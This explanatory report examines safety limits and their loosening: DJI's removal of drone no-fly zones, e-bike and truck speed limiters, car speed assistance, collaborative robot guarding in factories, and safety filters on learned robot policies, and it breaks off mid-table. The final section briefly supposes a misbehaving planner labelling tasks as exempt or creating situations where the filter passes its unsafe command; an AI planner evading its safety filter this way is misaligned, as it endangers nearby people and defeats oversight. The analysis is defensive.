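DJI also described the system as "educational" and said it was never a means of enforcement. That is hard to reconcile with a drone that would not take off until an employee had approved the flight.

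Brendan Schulman, who had Welsh's job before him, publicly disagreed with his old employer. In Popular Science's *New DJI drone policy could fuel even more conspiracy theories*, he says there was "substantial evidence" that automatic geofencing had contributed significantly to aviation safety, and warns of an enormous impact among pilots who know little about airspace. Less than a week before the American change, a DJI drone had reportedly collided with an aircraft fighting the Los Angeles wildfires. The collision made the timing look terrible, but the old system was still running in the United States then and had not prevented it.

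### Did incursions rise afterwards?

Reports of drones near airports published by the FAA rose from 1,674 in 2024 to 1,859 in 2025, the first year without the block, and totaled 919 in the first half of 2026, according to ABC7 New York's *7 On Your Side investigates increase in drone sightings near NYC airports* (2026). Magill (2026), in *FAA Data Shows Drone Sightings Near Airports Nearly Doubled in Second Quarter*, gives figures for every quarter except the first of 2025, which can be calculated by subtracting the other three quarters from that year's total.

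| Quarter | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| January to March | about 406 | 320 |
| April to June | 617 | 601 |
| July to September | 532 | – |
| October to December | 304 | – |

Sightings also rose by about half between winter and spring in 2025, so the weather probably explains much of the near-doubling a year later. Sightings in the first half of 2026 were about 10% lower than in the same months of 2025. The 11% rise in 2025 is also less alarming than it looks, because people were probably flying more. Requests approved through the FAA's automated system were 9.2% higher from January to November 2025 than a year earlier, according to Unmanned Airspace's *DJI drones account for more than 96% of US operations*. However, some of the extra requests may have come from pilots whom DJI's new warnings had sent to the FAA.

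Drone sightings are a poor measure of incursions. In June 2026 a JetBlue pilot reported hitting a drone at about 3,000 feet while approaching JFK airport in New York, but an inspection of the aircraft found no damage. Another report in the FAA's files describes a drone at 16,000 feet. The block also did not end everywhere on 13 January 2025, because owners had to connect the app to the internet and accept the update. An increase of a few dozen real incursions a year could easily go unnoticed in this data.

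Radio receivers that pick up Remote ID signals are more reliable. Wallace, Rice and colleagues (2025) used them in *Small Unmanned Aircraft System (sUAS) Traffic Analysis*, an FAA-funded study. They collected flight data between late 2023 and late 2024, while the American no-fly zones were still in force, and recorded one drone that took off from a fast-food restaurant and flew over a federal prison. They could not find a matching automated approval for 47% of 335 flights near the airport in Daytona Beach, Florida, and 68% of 376 flights near the airport in Terre Haute, Indiana. Some of the unmatched flights may have had another kind of permission.

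The study predicts that incursions will probably increase without the block, but it has no data from after its removal. Researchers could put the same receivers back in the same places and count the DJI drones that now fly where the old software would have stopped them.

The most direct evidence on warnings comes from a 2018 study at Embry-Riddle Aeronautical University, which compared drone flights with DJI's zones. It found the zones "relatively ineffective" unless they restricted the flight, AVweb reported. Zones that only showed a message, or that the pilot could easily override, did not seem to deter people much. DJI has since converted all its zones to this kind.

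The evidence suggests that the block stopped some ordinary pilots and that removing it has not caused a large increase in danger near airports. The pilots it stopped were probably not criminals. Newsday reported that when the sheriff's office in Suffolk County, New York, monitored restricted airspace around an airport in 2025, the people flying drones there included estate agents' photographers and hobbyists.

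### Speed limiters on bikes and trucks

In the European Union, an electric bike counts as a bicycle only if its motor is rated at no more than 250 watts and stops helping at 25 km/h. Above either limit it is legally a moped, which needs type approval, insurance and a number plate. Electric scooters have similar limits that vary by country, for example 20 km/h in Germany. Sellers offer kits and apps that raise the limit, which appeal to people who commute 15 kilometres with a motor that cuts out on flat roads.

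A bike at 45 km/h has more than three times the kinetic energy it has at 25 km/h, and its brakes may not be designed for that. Riders and pedestrians on shared paths both bear much of the risk, and pedestrians can't tell a modified bike from a legal one until it is close.

France made it a crime in 2019 to remove the limiter from an electric bike. The European product standard for electric bikes requires manufacturers to make tampering harder, and some motors now cut the assistance when they detect an implausible speed signal. Dutch police put suspect bikes on a portable roller bench to measure how fast the motor will drive the wheel. Officers mostly stop bikes that already look too fast, so the share that fails reflects how well they spot modified bikes rather than how many riders have removed the limiter.

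Trucks have had speed limiters for much longer. EU law keeps heavy goods vehicles to 90 km/h. A driver who could do 100 km/h for a normal nine-hour driving day would cover up to 90 kilometres more, and would earn more if paid by distance.

Driving a truck at 100 km/h instead of 90 increases air resistance by about 23%, and the haulier pays for the fuel. Many large American fleets voluntarily limit their trucks' speed to save fuel, while owner-drivers have fought a legal requirement, which the US government proposed in 2016 and withdrew in 2025. The driver who would gain most from removing a speed limiter therefore often works for a company that would lose money from it.

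European trucks also carry a *tachograph*, a device that records speed and driving time, and approved workshops must inspect and seal it every two years. Police can read the record at the roadside. People tamper with tachographs as well as limiters, and the record is a separate check on the limiter only if the two devices use different speed signals.

### A limit that drivers may switch off

Since July 2024 every new car sold in the EU has had *intelligent speed assistance*. The system reads speed signs with a camera, usually together with a digital map. When the driver exceeds the limit, it sounds a warning, vibrates, pushes back against the driver's foot or reduces power, depending on the model. The driver can override it by pressing the accelerator harder, or switch it off until the next time the car starts.

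Turning off the speed-warning system is legal and leaves the car unmodified, so roadside inspections can't show how often people do it. Estimates have to come from drivers' reports or carmakers' data. Drivers have a motive to turn it off, because a camera that misreads a sign sets off a false alarm on a road where the driver knows the real limit.

The reset makes switching off more tedious. Someone who starts the car three times a day has to do it about 1,100 times a year, whereas the workers in the German machine study needed about 12 minutes, once, to defeat a guard. How much the reset discourages drivers depends on the carmaker's design, since five steps through a menu might deter most people while a shortcut button on the steering wheel might deter hardly anyone.

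### Comparing the four

| | Drone no-fly zones | Electric bike limiters | Truck limiters | Speed assistance in cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who gains from removal | Pilots; DJI, which saves staff and complaints | Riders; kit sellers | Drivers and some hauliers, less the extra fuel | Drivers |
| Who bears the risk | Mostly people in aircraft | Riders and pedestrians | Mostly people in smaller vehicles | Everyone on the road |
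| Ease of removal | Hard for most pilots, trivial for DJI | Easy on many models | Harder, because of seals and inspections | A few seconds, but again at every start |
| Chance of detection | Low for a modified drone; DJI announced its own change | Low without a roadside test | Fairly good, from the speed record | Very low, and switching off is legal |

Whether the person who gains from removing a limit also bears the risk explains less than one might expect. People pay to remove the limits on both drones and electric bikes, though a pilot whose drone strays into an airport's approach path is in no danger and an electric bike rider can be badly hurt.

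Detection seems to matter more. A truck records its speed whether or not anyone has an accident, and somebody other than the driver reads the record. Remote ID was supposed to do a similar job for drones once the block was gone. But Wallace and colleagues found that receivers pick up the signal only at fairly short range, and researchers at Ruhr University Bochum found that users could override the tracking on several DJI models.

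The legal basis of a limit mainly affects what the manufacturer can do. DJI introduced geofencing voluntarily, and Welsh was right that no regulator had required it, so when it became a nuisance the company could end it with an app update. A European carmaker may find speed assistance just as unpopular with customers, but it can't sell a new car without it and can only make it easier to turn off.

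Of the four cases, truck speed limiters have the strongest support. The law requires them, an independent record shows when they have been removed, and many owners save fuel by keeping them. Some drivers and hauliers still tamper with them. Four cases are too few to show how much each condition contributes, but DJI's no-fly zones had none of the three.

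## How are collaborative robots set up and guarded in real factories?

A cobot can work without a fence because it is slow, weak or quick to react when somebody comes close. These limits slow production. A factory that finds its cobot too slow can fence it in and run it faster, or add scanners that slow it only when people are near. It can also raise the limits and leave the robot in the open, which is the dangerous choice. Nobody seems to have counted how often factories do any of these. The few small surveys suggest that most cobots run without a fence, but none of them covered whether anyone raised the limits later.

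### Four ways to run a cobot near people

OSHwiki, the online encyclopedia of the European Union's workplace safety agency, describes four methods of human-robot collaboration. In a *monitored stop*, the robot halts when a person enters its workspace and stays still, with its power on, until the person leaves. In *hand guiding*, the person steers the arm with a control such as a joystick, and the arm stops when they let go. Cobots usually use the other two methods. *Speed and separation monitoring* lets the person and robot move at the same time, and *power and force limiting* also allows them to touch. IBF Solutions lists all of these except the monitored stop as types of collaboration in the 2025 robot standard.

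The manufacturer decides how fast and strong a cobot's arm can be, and an integrator, who may be an outside contractor or one of the factory's own staff, sets the robot up for the job. *Collaborative Robotics* (Jocelyn, Burlet-Vienney and colleagues, 2019), a study for Quebec's workplace safety institute, found that user manuals describe a cobot as partly completed machinery and make the integrator responsible for assessing the risks. The integrator then sets the maximum speed, the force at which the arm stops and the zones in which it must slow down.

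The risk assessment is supposed to justify these numbers, but it is often the weakest step. Guertler, Amin and colleagues (2022) interviewed people across the Australian cobot industry for *Principles to support safe design of collaborative robotic systems* and found that testing and risk assessment were the least consistent safety practices among companies that use cobots.

### What researchers saw in Quebec

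Jocelyn and her colleagues contacted 14 companies and found only four that had a collaborative robot installed or on the way. In 2015 only one of the four was using collaborative robots in production. The study therefore shows how integrators choose limits but provides very little evidence about what happens to those limits afterwards.

The company with working cobots made metal products. One cobot took parts from a press brake, a machine that bends sheet metal, and stacked them on a pallet. The company chose a cobot partly because a fence would have blocked a traffic lane. The arm moved at up to 1,000 millimetres per second until a laser scanner detected somebody, then slowed to 250. In two other cells, the scanners halved a production speed that was already low.

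The integrator, who also set the force limits, had picked the reduced speed by eye and first heard of the standard's collaborative methods from the researchers. A speed of 250 millimetres per second may well be safe for that job, but no calculation supported it, so someone could later raise it to 400 on judgment alone.

An automation company was demonstrating a two-armed robot for a client and had added no safeguards. The company relied instead on the robot's built-in vision system, weak motors and sprung joints, and on the low weight of the plastic parts. At another metal company, the integrator was converting a conventional robot with a 35-tonne payload and testing six laser scanners and four cameras to detect people around it.

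An aerospace company was planning to install two small cobots where two busy aisles met. A scanner would slow them and a light curtain would stop them. Because space was tight, the system could detect people only at short range, so the robots had to work more slowly to stop in time. The client wanted the scanner mainly to spare the brakes from repeated stops, so in this case the safer design also served production. But the integrator had estimated that the risk required the highest performance level, which the robots' safety functions could not reach. The researchers concluded that the robots should be fenced off unless the integrator had overestimated the risk.

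In three of the four companies, the researchers judged that safety was not a priority compared with production during the installation.

### How much the limits get in the way

People seem to discover the drawbacks of a cobot after they buy it. Salunkhe, Romero and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Hype Cycle of Collaborative Robot Applications*, surveyed 78 people from 15 organisations in Sweden and Denmark. Of the 19 who had installed a cobot, ten said that cobots did not meet other requirements "such as speed, reach, reluctance from operators". Only two of the 59 who had not yet installed one named this as a challenge. The answer combines three complaints, so it doesn't show how many people found the robot too slow. The two groups are also different people, so the survey didn't measure how anyone's view changed after installation.

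Sanneman, Fourie and Shah (2020) interviewed robot makers, manufacturers and research institutes in Germany, France and Italy for the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's *The State of Industrial Robotics*. They heard similar complaints that cobots were too slow for some industrial work or could not lift enough.

*Robot Safety in Industry 4.0* (2025), from the German manufacturing research institute Fraunhofer IPA, is based on a survey of 203 people across Europe in winter 2024 and 20 interviews. Of the participants with experience of risk assessment, 53% found current safety technology inadequate for reducing the risks of fenceless robots. They blamed poor economics, sensors' limited ability to interpret their surroundings, and difficulties with tools and parts. Participants also said it was a challenge to meet the desired cycle time, the time a robot takes per part. Many questions had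 far fewer than 203 answers (one on risk assessment had 50), so the percentages are less precise than the full sample size suggests.

Whether a cobot is slower than manual work depends on the task. *Zooming in on the Impact of Collaborative Robot Arms in Manufacturing Workplaces* (Wolffgramm, Corporaal and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with 36 managers and operators at 15 small and medium-sized Dutch manufacturers. One firm's welding cobot handled products three times as fast as the manual process it replaced. But at all four firms that used cobots to load and unload machines, operators thought they could do the job faster themselves. One of these firms deliberately ran its cobot at reduced speed to make the process more stable.

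The firms with slow cobots compensated by preparing the robot before going home and letting it work through the evening, or even the night. Longer hours reduce the pressure to raise the speed limit, at least where the robot can run unattended and the firm has enough parts to feed it.

### Slow and open, fenced and fast, or slowed by scanners

The options differ most in what the robot does when nobody is near. In Quebec, the worker at the press brake spent about one hour a day near the machine, down from eight before the cobot arrived. Suppose a robot can safely move at 250 millimetres per second near people and 1,000 otherwise, and its output depends only on its speed. The table gives its output as a share of what it would produce at full speed for the whole eight-hour shift.

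| Set-up | Person nearby for 1 hour | Person nearby for 4 hours |
|---|---|---|
| No fence or scanner, always slow | 25% | 25% |
| Fence, robot stops while the person is inside | 88% | 50% |
| Scanner, robot slows while the person is near | 91% | 63% |

When people seldom come close, a robot behind a fence produces almost as much as one with a scanner. The robot with a scanner produces more when they come often, provided the site has room for the scanner. At a busy junction like the one in the aerospace plant, people just walking past would also slow the robot. The slow, open robot produces the least in both columns, but it needs the least equipment, and its speed doesn't matter if another machine sets the pace.

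Most cobots probably do jobs that would allow any of these arrangements. *Demystifying Collaborative Industrial Robots* (2020), by the International Federation of Robotics, the industry's trade body, reports that robot and worker most commonly share a space but take turns working. For *Collaborative or Simply Uncaged?* (2020), Michaelis, Siebert-Evenstone and colleagues interviewed nine manufacturing experts, who described most interaction between workers and cobots as little more than pressing start and stop buttons.

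The Scandinavian survey comes closest to measuring how many cobots are fenced. In it, 19 installers reported which type of collaboration suited their application. Based on the survey's percentages, two chose a robot in a cage, nine chose working side by side in separate spaces without a cage, six chose taking turns in a shared space, and two chose working on separate tasks in a shared space. None chose working on the same part at the same time. That would mean about one cobot in ten is fenced. But the sample is tiny, several respondents may have had the same robot in mind, and what suits an application may not be what the factory built.

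In the MIT interview study, Sanneman and colleagues mention a caged cobot as an example of how a company could miss the point of the technology. They don't say how many companies cage their cobots, although the interviews are sometimes taken as evidence that companies do.

A survey by Veo Robotics, which sells an alternative to fences, gives a much higher figure. Kara (2022), in *Manufacturer survey details impact of robotics integration on facilities and workers*, reports that it covered about 500 manufacturers in the United States, Britain and Japan. Full fencing was the most common safeguard, at 41%, followed by light curtains (17%) and area scanners (14%). Power-and-force-limited robots came to 9%. These figures cover all industrial robots, most of which are not cobots, so they don't measure how many cobots are fenced. More than a fifth of respondents said that false alarms from existing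 safeguards stopped production at least every couple of hours, though Veo had a commercial reason to stress such drawbacks.

The best figure on scanner use comes from Fraunhofer IPA, which found that more than 40% of participants reported using laser scanners, light curtains, or limits on the robot's joints and space. The question covered several kinds of fenceless robots, and the summary doesn't separate the three measures. Three of the four Quebec companies had added scanners or were planning to. That doesn't fit well with IFR's *How Robots Work alongside Humans*, which tells buyers that cobots most often need no additional safety measures. Four companies are too few to refute a claim about a whole industry, but IFR represents robot makers and has an interest in making installation sound easy.

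### Did anyone raise the limits afterwards?

None of these studies compared a cobot's settings at installation with its settings a year or more later. Jocelyn and colleagues suggested returning to their four companies after a few years. Injury records don't provide this comparison either, because they rarely describe how a robot was guarded, let alone how fast it was allowed to move.

The studies show that factories have both a motive and an opportunity to loosen robot safety settings. The motive comes from cycle time and operators' impatience. The main obstacle is a password, which all four Quebec robots required for changes to the safety settings. The researchers found no written procedure for such changes at any of the companies. At the aerospace company, only the integrator knew the password. This prevents operators from changing the settings, but it leaves the decision to one person,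 whom the client may also call when the robot is too slow.

The experts Fraunhofer IPA interviewed asked for safety assessments that concentrate on likely human behaviour rather than theoretical scenarios, and this may be the next source of pressure to loosen safety limits. Some of those scenarios are probably far-fetched, but a limit chosen only for likely behaviour leaves little margin for unlikely cases, such as a worker who bends down to pick up a dropped part and puts their head in the arm's path.

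Guertler and colleagues describe one clear case of people changing a safeguard after installation, though on a film set. The crew covered the cobot's red light, which showed that it was operating, because it interfered with the lighting of the scene. They briefed the staff, showed the actors how the robot would move, and put it on standby when a situation became too complex. These precautions depended on everyone remembering the briefing.

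### Why a fence is a legitimate answer

A cobot has strict contact limits because it might hit someone. If a fence keeps everyone out while the arm is moving, the fence does the same job as those limits, so the factory can run the robot as fast as the machine and the fence allow.

Sanneman and colleagues see caging a cobot as a waste, since the robot could have worked closer to people and done more varied tasks. That criticism is reasonable, but it is about economics rather than safety. The Australian integrators asked customers whether the job needed collaboration. If a customer couldn't show that it did, the integrators recommended a fence or an ordinary industrial robot.

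A fence does bring back the interlocked door and the temptation to defeat it, but an inspector can see a taped switch.

Raising the limits on an open cobot leaves no such trace, and it weakens several protections at once. Raising the speed from 250 to 500 millimetres per second quadruples the arm's kinetic energy, and raising it to 1,000 multiplies the energy by 16. The arm may also detect collisions less reliably. Jocelyn and colleagues report that the cobots at two of the companies they studied detected collisions only at low speed. At some of the companies, the arm moved at the height of a worker's head, and the technical specification of the time gave no permissible force for the head.

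People near the robot would also be relying on outdated experience. Workers in Quebec overcame their anxiety by testing whether the robot stopped when it hit something. A test at the old speed is weak evidence of how the robot will behave at the new one, but the robot looks the same, so nobody has a reason to repeat the test. The Dutch operators also came to trust their machines. In nine of the 15 firms they monitored the cobot less over time, and one welder said its safety made them less alert.

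Raising the speed limit of an unfenced robot can still be justified if the integrator measures the contact force again at the higher speed and confirms that it stays within the limits for the part of the body at risk. The robot standard describes how to make these measurements. A factory that skips them gives up the protection that made a fence unnecessary.

A fence also protects the people outside it whatever a robot's AI planner commands, provided it is strong enough to contain the arm and anything the arm throws. Factories can put a cobot behind a fence when strict limits make it too slow. A general-purpose robot that has to move among people can't be fenced off, so its owner has one fewer safe way to make it faster.

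## What does a strict safety filter cost a learned robot policy, and when can it be loosened safely?

People near an unfenced general-purpose robot depend on its safety filter. In experiments from 2025 and 2026, filters eliminated anywhere from almost none to nearly all of a learned policy's successful runs. The loss depended heavily on what the robot did after the filter rejected a motion. Owners who find the loss too great can loosen the filter in several ways, but only some of these keep its guarantee against a misbehaving planner.

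### How a filter preserves a way out

According to Hsu and colleagues, a safety filter has three parts. The *fallback* is a maneuver that keeps the robot safe, such as braking to a stop. The *monitor* checks whether the fallback would still work after a proposed motion. If a motion fails this check, the *intervention rule* determines whether the filter corrects it or replaces it with the fallback.

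Suppose a delivery robot is rolling towards a wall. At each step, the monitor checks whether the robot could still stop in time after making the planner's next move. If it could, the robot makes the move. Otherwise it brakes, and it has room to stop because the previous move passed the same check. The monitor only requires that the robot always be able to stop in time, so the robot may never have to brake hard.

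Hsu and colleagues prove that this reasoning keeps the robot safe whatever the planner proposes, provided that the robot starts in a situation from which the fallback works and the designers' assumptions about the world are true. A filter can therefore contain an incompetent or misbehaving planner.

Many filters set conservativeness with a single number, γ (gamma). Their designers write a formula, h, for the clearance the robot has left, with zero marking the edge of the safe set. If the robot can always keep h from shrinking too fast, the formula is a *control barrier function*. The filter then allows a motion only if

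h(next) − h(now) ≥ −γ h(now)

where γ is greater than 0 and at most 1. In words, the robot may use up at most a fraction γ of its remaining clearance in one step.

With γ = 0.08, a robot with 1 metre of clearance can use up at most 8 centimetres in the first step, 7.4 in the second and less in each step after that. Its clearance after n steps is at least 0.92^n metres, so it needs at least 28 steps to come within 10 centimetres of the edge. With γ = 0.55, its clearance can fall to 45 centimetres, then 20, then 9, so it can get that close in 3 steps.

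Neither robot ever crosses the edge, because each step uses only part of the remaining clearance, but the strict setting makes the robot slow down earlier. If the filter runs 20 times a second, the strict setting allows a closing speed of up to 1.6 metres per second at 1 metre of clearance and 0.16 at 10 centimetres. The permissive setting allows up to 11 and 1.1 metres per second at the same distances.

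The choice of h also matters. If h were just the distance to the wall, the permissive filter would let the robot travel at 1.1 metres per second when it is 10 centimetres away. A robot that can brake at 2 metres per second squared needs 30 centimetres to stop from that speed, so it would hit the wall. A valid h has to take braking into account, for instance by measuring the clearance that would be left if the robot braked now.

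Kim, Kee and Panagou (2024), in *Learning to Refine Input Constrained Control Barrier Functions*, call finding such a formula for complicated robots an open challenge, especially when motor power is limited. They warn that badly chosen fixed parameters can make a robot too cautious or unsafe. The rule that every γ is safe therefore applies only to a filter whose h is valid.

### Why overrides hurt learned policies

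*From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment* (Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues, 2025) studied *diffusion policies*, which turn random noise into a short sequence of movements resembling human demonstrations. People usually record demonstrations without a safety filter, so a filter that pushes the arm sideways can force the policy to continue from an unfamiliar position, the problem Huang and colleagues observed. The policy's next movements may then set off the filter again.

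A classical motion planner that computes a new route from wherever the arm is should cope better. However, some classical controllers fail in much the same way. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) tested filters on controllers that followed fixed, hand-written plans. Some robots jittered in front of an obstacle without getting past it, and others ended up with the gripper at an angle from which it could no longer grasp the block. The ability to continue from an unexpected position matters more than whether the controller is learned, but learned policies often lack that ability.

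The Römer team ran their policies 100 times on each of three simulated tasks, with an obstacle moving around the table. The average success rate was 0.91 without a filter, 0.04 with a control barrier filter, and 0.72 with the team's own method, *path-consistent braking*.

Braking caused no measurable part of the drop in success rate from 0.91 to 0.72. Both filters needed a version of the software that converts commands for the robot's hand into joint movements, and the conversion lost some precision. With the conversion but no active filter, the success rate was already down to 0.70. The barrier filter cut it from 0.70 to 0.04.

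Path-consistent braking changes how fast the arm moves but never where it goes:

1. The policy produces a batch of movements, and the software turns them into one smooth path with a planned speed.
2. Up to 1,000 times a second, the filter considers the next small piece of that motion followed by a full stop along the same path.
3. It calculates all the space that the arm could occupy during this time, and all the space that a nearby person or object could reach, given limits on their speed and on measurement error.
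4. If the two don't overlap, the arm moves on. In tasks that involve touching a person, the filter also allows an overlap if the arm's energy is below an injury limit.
5. Otherwise the arm carries out the last stop that passed the check. It resumes along the path once the way is clear.

The policy receives camera images and joint angles but no speeds, so a slow or stationary arm resembles a normal moment in the training data. If the policy also received speeds, the braking could be unfamiliar to it.

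On a real arm, the policies succeeded in 79% of runs without the filter and 80% with it. The unfiltered arm broke a safety limit in every run, and the filtered arm never did. In a task where the robot put red blocks in a box while a person removed green ones, it succeeded in 80% of runs with braking and 43% with the barrier filter.

Braking works best when the obstacle will soon move away by itself. A person usually moves their hand, but a vase in the arm's path stops the robot until somebody moves it. The researchers leave stationary obstacles, which a household robot would often encounter, to future work.

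### What filters cost in the 2026 experiments

A filter's safety record means little without the robot's success rate at its tasks. *MANIGUARD* (2026), a set of tests for robot manipulation, found that between half and four-fifths of the apparent safety of policies without task-specific training came from runs in which the robot never engaged with the objects it was supposed to handle. Among policies with that training, 6 to 21% of successful runs broke a safety rule.

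A robot policy can keep most of its task success under a barrier filter. Agarwal (2026), in *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards*, added one to a general-purpose vision-language-action model. The filter surrounds the gripper, wrist and forearm with five imaginary ellipsoids to keep them away from an object that the robot shouldn't touch. In simulation, the share of runs in which the robot disturbed the object fell from 65.6% to 27.3%, while task success fell only from 62.9% to 61.4%.

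It is unclear why this policy kept working when Römer's diffusion policies did not, because the tasks, obstacles and policies all differed. One plausible explanation is that a large model trained on varied data recovers better from a push, but neither study tested this.

Agarwal's tests with a stationary object show how a filter can get more blame than it deserves. The robot failed in 40% of runs without the filter and 38% with it. But with the filter, more of the failures were safe. Runs in which the robot failed but disturbed nothing rose from 1.5% to 21.9% of all runs. An owner who sees a fifth of runs end this way could easily conclude that the filter is stopping the robot from working, although the robot failed about as often without it.

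The battery-recycling experiments separate the effect of the fallback from that of the filter's other settings. A simulated arm carries a conducting object past two battery terminals, and the danger is a short circuit if the object comes close to both. Without a filter, the arm completed 44.8% of runs and came within 20 millimetres of both terminals in 26.9%. *Runtime Safety Filtering for Two-Terminal Hazards in Robotic Battery Recycling* compared four fallbacks with the forbidden zone and its margin fixed:

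- When the arm held still after a rejected motion, success fell to about 14%, and 4 to 5% of runs were still hazardous.
- When it retreated from the terminals, success stayed at about 43 to 44%, and hazardous runs fell to about 2%.
- When it made a small correction close to the original command, success was 44 to 47%, but 11 to 16% of runs were hazardous.
- When it tried a fixed list of alternative motions and took the first acceptable one, success was 39 to 52%, and 16 to 36% of runs were hazardous.

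The filter intervened in about 21% of steps when its fallback was to hold still and only 2% when it was to retreat. Holding still probably left the arm beside the terminals, where the policy kept proposing motions that the filter rejected. Small corrections let the arm keep working, but close to the danger. If people complain that a filter freezes the robot, an integrator may therefore do better to replace the fallback than to shrink the margin.

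Other filters use a *world model*, software that simulates what a motion will do. In *Detecting Is Not Choosing*, Bolla (2026) tested the ideal case, in which the world model is an exact copy of the simulated world. If the policy's first motion would break a safety rule, the filter tries 15 alternatives and picks the one with the fewest violations. If all of them are unsafe, it also tries lifting the arm out of the way. On one set of ten tasks, the share of safe runs rose from 70.5% to 94.0%, while task success fell from 88.0% to 83.0%. The share of runs that were both safe and successful rose by 19.5 percentage points.

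No robot has an exact copy of the real world. Bolla's learned models were good at recognising dangerous situations but barely better than chance at telling which of 16 possible motions was the safe one. A typical error of about 3 millimetres in object positions removed 70% of the safety gain on one set of tasks and 34% on another. When the first choice was unsafe, the exact filter needed 5 to 8 seconds on average to find a better one, but the robot makes a new decision every quarter of a second. The result shows what a filter with perfect foresight could achieve, and nobody can install such a filter yet.

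*Dexterous In-Hand Object Pose Reaching with Learned Safety Filters* (Chuang, Shah and colleagues, 2026) reports the most extensive test on real hardware. A robot hand had to turn and shift an object into one position after another without dropping it. Adding a learned filter that makes small corrections to the policy's commands reduced drops from 16 to 4 in 1,200 attempts, but it also reduced the share of target positions reached from 95.2% to 91.5%.

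With the filter, the hand missed 44 more targets and dropped objects 12 fewer times. It missed 29 more targets with a rubber duck to prevent 5 drops, which few owners would accept, but only 3 more with a wineglass to prevent 2 drops, which most probably would. The hand also reached an average of 43 of 50 targets before the first drop, up from 32. The filter's conservativeness is adjustable, and in simulation, more conservative settings generally led to fewer drops but more missed targets.

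The table puts the main results side by side.

| Study | What counted as harm | Harm without and with the filter | Task success without and with the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chuang and colleagues | Dropping the object | 1.3% → 0.3% | 95.2% → 91.5% |
| Agarwal, moving hazards | Disturbing another object | 65.6% → 27.3% | 62.9% → 61.4% |
| *Runtime Safety Filtering for Two-Terminal Hazards in Robotic Battery Recycling*, retreating | Coming close to both terminals | 26.9% → 1.6% | 44.8% → 42.7% |
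| The same filter, holding still | Coming close to both terminals | 26.9% → 3.6% | 44.8% → 14.6% |
| Bolla, ten-task set | Breaking any of several safety rules | 29.5% → 6.0% | 88.0% → 83.0% |

Except in the case of the arm that held still, these filters lowered task success modestly, by at most five percentage points. However, all the results except the Chuang team's come from simulation. Training the policy together with the filter may reduce this loss further, since *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) describes policies trained this way that learn to avoid unnecessary overrides.

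### Which changes keep the guarantee?

An owner who still wants a faster robot can raise γ without losing the guarantee, as long as h is valid and the robot stays in its operational design domain, the conditions under which the designers' assumptions are true. The robot will get closer to the edge of the safe set, and sooner, but no planner can make it leave the set. A smoother intervention rule or a better fallback also keeps the guarantee if the same proof holds for the new combination.

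Lowering the filter's assumed maximum human speed is a different kind of change, because it alters an assumption of the proof. The guarantee in *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (2024) assumes that no part of a person's body approaches the robot faster than 1.6 metres per second, a figure from an ISO standard. It also assumes that errors in measuring the person's position stay within a known limit.

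*Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (2026) gives an example of a robot that moves at 1 metre per second, takes 0.2 seconds to react and then brakes at 2 metres per second squared, so it stops after 0.7 seconds. In that time a person walking at 1.6 metres per second covers 1.12 metres and the robot covers 0.45. With 0.33 metres added for measurement error and reach, the robot has to keep 1.90 metres away from the person.

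If an integrator halves the assumed walking speed to 0.8 metres per second, the required distance drops to 1.34 metres. The robot can then work in much tighter spaces, and there are no collisions as long as people walk slowly. But if someone approaches at the original 1.6 metres per second, the person and the robot together cover 1.57 metres before the robot stops, so they collide even if every sensor is perfect and the filter works exactly as configured.

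Some filters automatically narrow the expected range of human behaviour after observing people. Hsu and colleagues similarly conclude that these filters usually lose their safety guarantee for all future time unless the designers add further assumptions. Even the standard figure of 1.6 metres per second may be too low for homes, since a child running through a kitchen can move faster.

If an integrator shrinks the forbidden zone, the filter still guarantees that the robot stays out of the smaller zone. For example, if the zone extends 20 centimetres from a person's body and the integrator cuts it to 10, the filter still keeps the robot out of the remaining 10. This does no harm if the outer half was only extra caution, but if the designers included it to cover sensor error, the robot can touch the person while its measurements place it outside the zone.

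In the battery experiments, hazardous runs rose from 1.6% to 12.0% when the filter's estimate of the carried object's size was typically off by 10 millimetres. Much larger errors in the position of the terminals had less effect, probably because an error in the object's size shifts every measured clearance in the same direction.

Switching the filter off for certain tasks removes the safety guarantee during those tasks and can leave the robot without it afterwards, because the proof requires the robot to start in a situation from which the fallback works. If the filter comes back on while the arm is moving fast towards someone's face, it may be too late to stop. Also, if the planner identifies the task, a misbehaving planner can label any task as exempt.

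| Change | What remains of the guarantee, with the other assumptions true |
|---|---|
| Raising γ, with a valid h | All of it |
| Changing the fallback or intervention rule, with a new proof | All of it |
| Assuming slower people or smaller sensor errors | It fails when people are faster or errors larger than assumed |
| Shrinking the forbidden zone | It covers only the smaller zone |
| Switching the filter off for some tasks | None during those tasks, and none afterwards unless the robot can still recover |

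The table describes an ideal filter, but many filters in use have no safety guarantee. When the battery researchers relaxed a setting that works like γ from 0.5 to 0.9, hazardous runs rose from 10.9% to 17.7%, because their filter uses an approximate correction and looks only three steps ahead. Relaxing learned filters, such as the one on the robot hand, probably also makes them less safe.

Agarwal's filter also lets the robot carry out the policy's original command when its calculation finds no safe correction. That may be tolerable with a well-behaved policy, but a hostile planner could try to create such situations.

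A robot can also leave its operational design domain without anyone changing a setting. Payload, heat, wear and the floor surface all affect how quickly it stops. In the walking example, if a heavier load halves the braking to 1 metre per second squared, the required distance rises from 1.90 to 2.95 metres. A filter that still uses the old braking value would let the robot come more than a metre too close. γ matters a great deal outside the domain because only the unused clearance protects people from this error.

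### A filter that relaxes when the policy is confident

This suggests a compromise in which the filter is strict where the policy might fail and permissive where the policy is reliable. Borquez and Fisac (2026), in *Confidence-Modulated Safety Filtering for End-to-End Policies*, tested the idea on simulated small racing cars. A learned policy sets each car's steering and speed from laser scanner readings. The filter applies the γ condition, where h measures the clearance along the best of three emergency stops (straight ahead, full left or full right).

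A separate network scores the policy's confidence. It is trained to compress and reconstruct the policy's sensor readings, so it reproduces familiar readings well and unfamiliar ones badly. A large reconstruction error counts as low confidence. The filter's γ ranges from 0.08 at zero confidence to 0.55 at full confidence.

The policy had trained only on tracks with gentle left-hand corners. The test tracks had sharper corners, including right turns. Each version of the car drove 60 laps. For the second half of the test, the researchers reduced tyre friction from 1.05 to 0.6 but didn't change the filter's model, which assumed normal grip. This put the car outside the filter's operational design domain.

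| Filter | Crashes, normal grip | Lap time, normal grip | Crashes, slippery track | Lap time, slippery track |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45 | 23.6 s | 60 | – |
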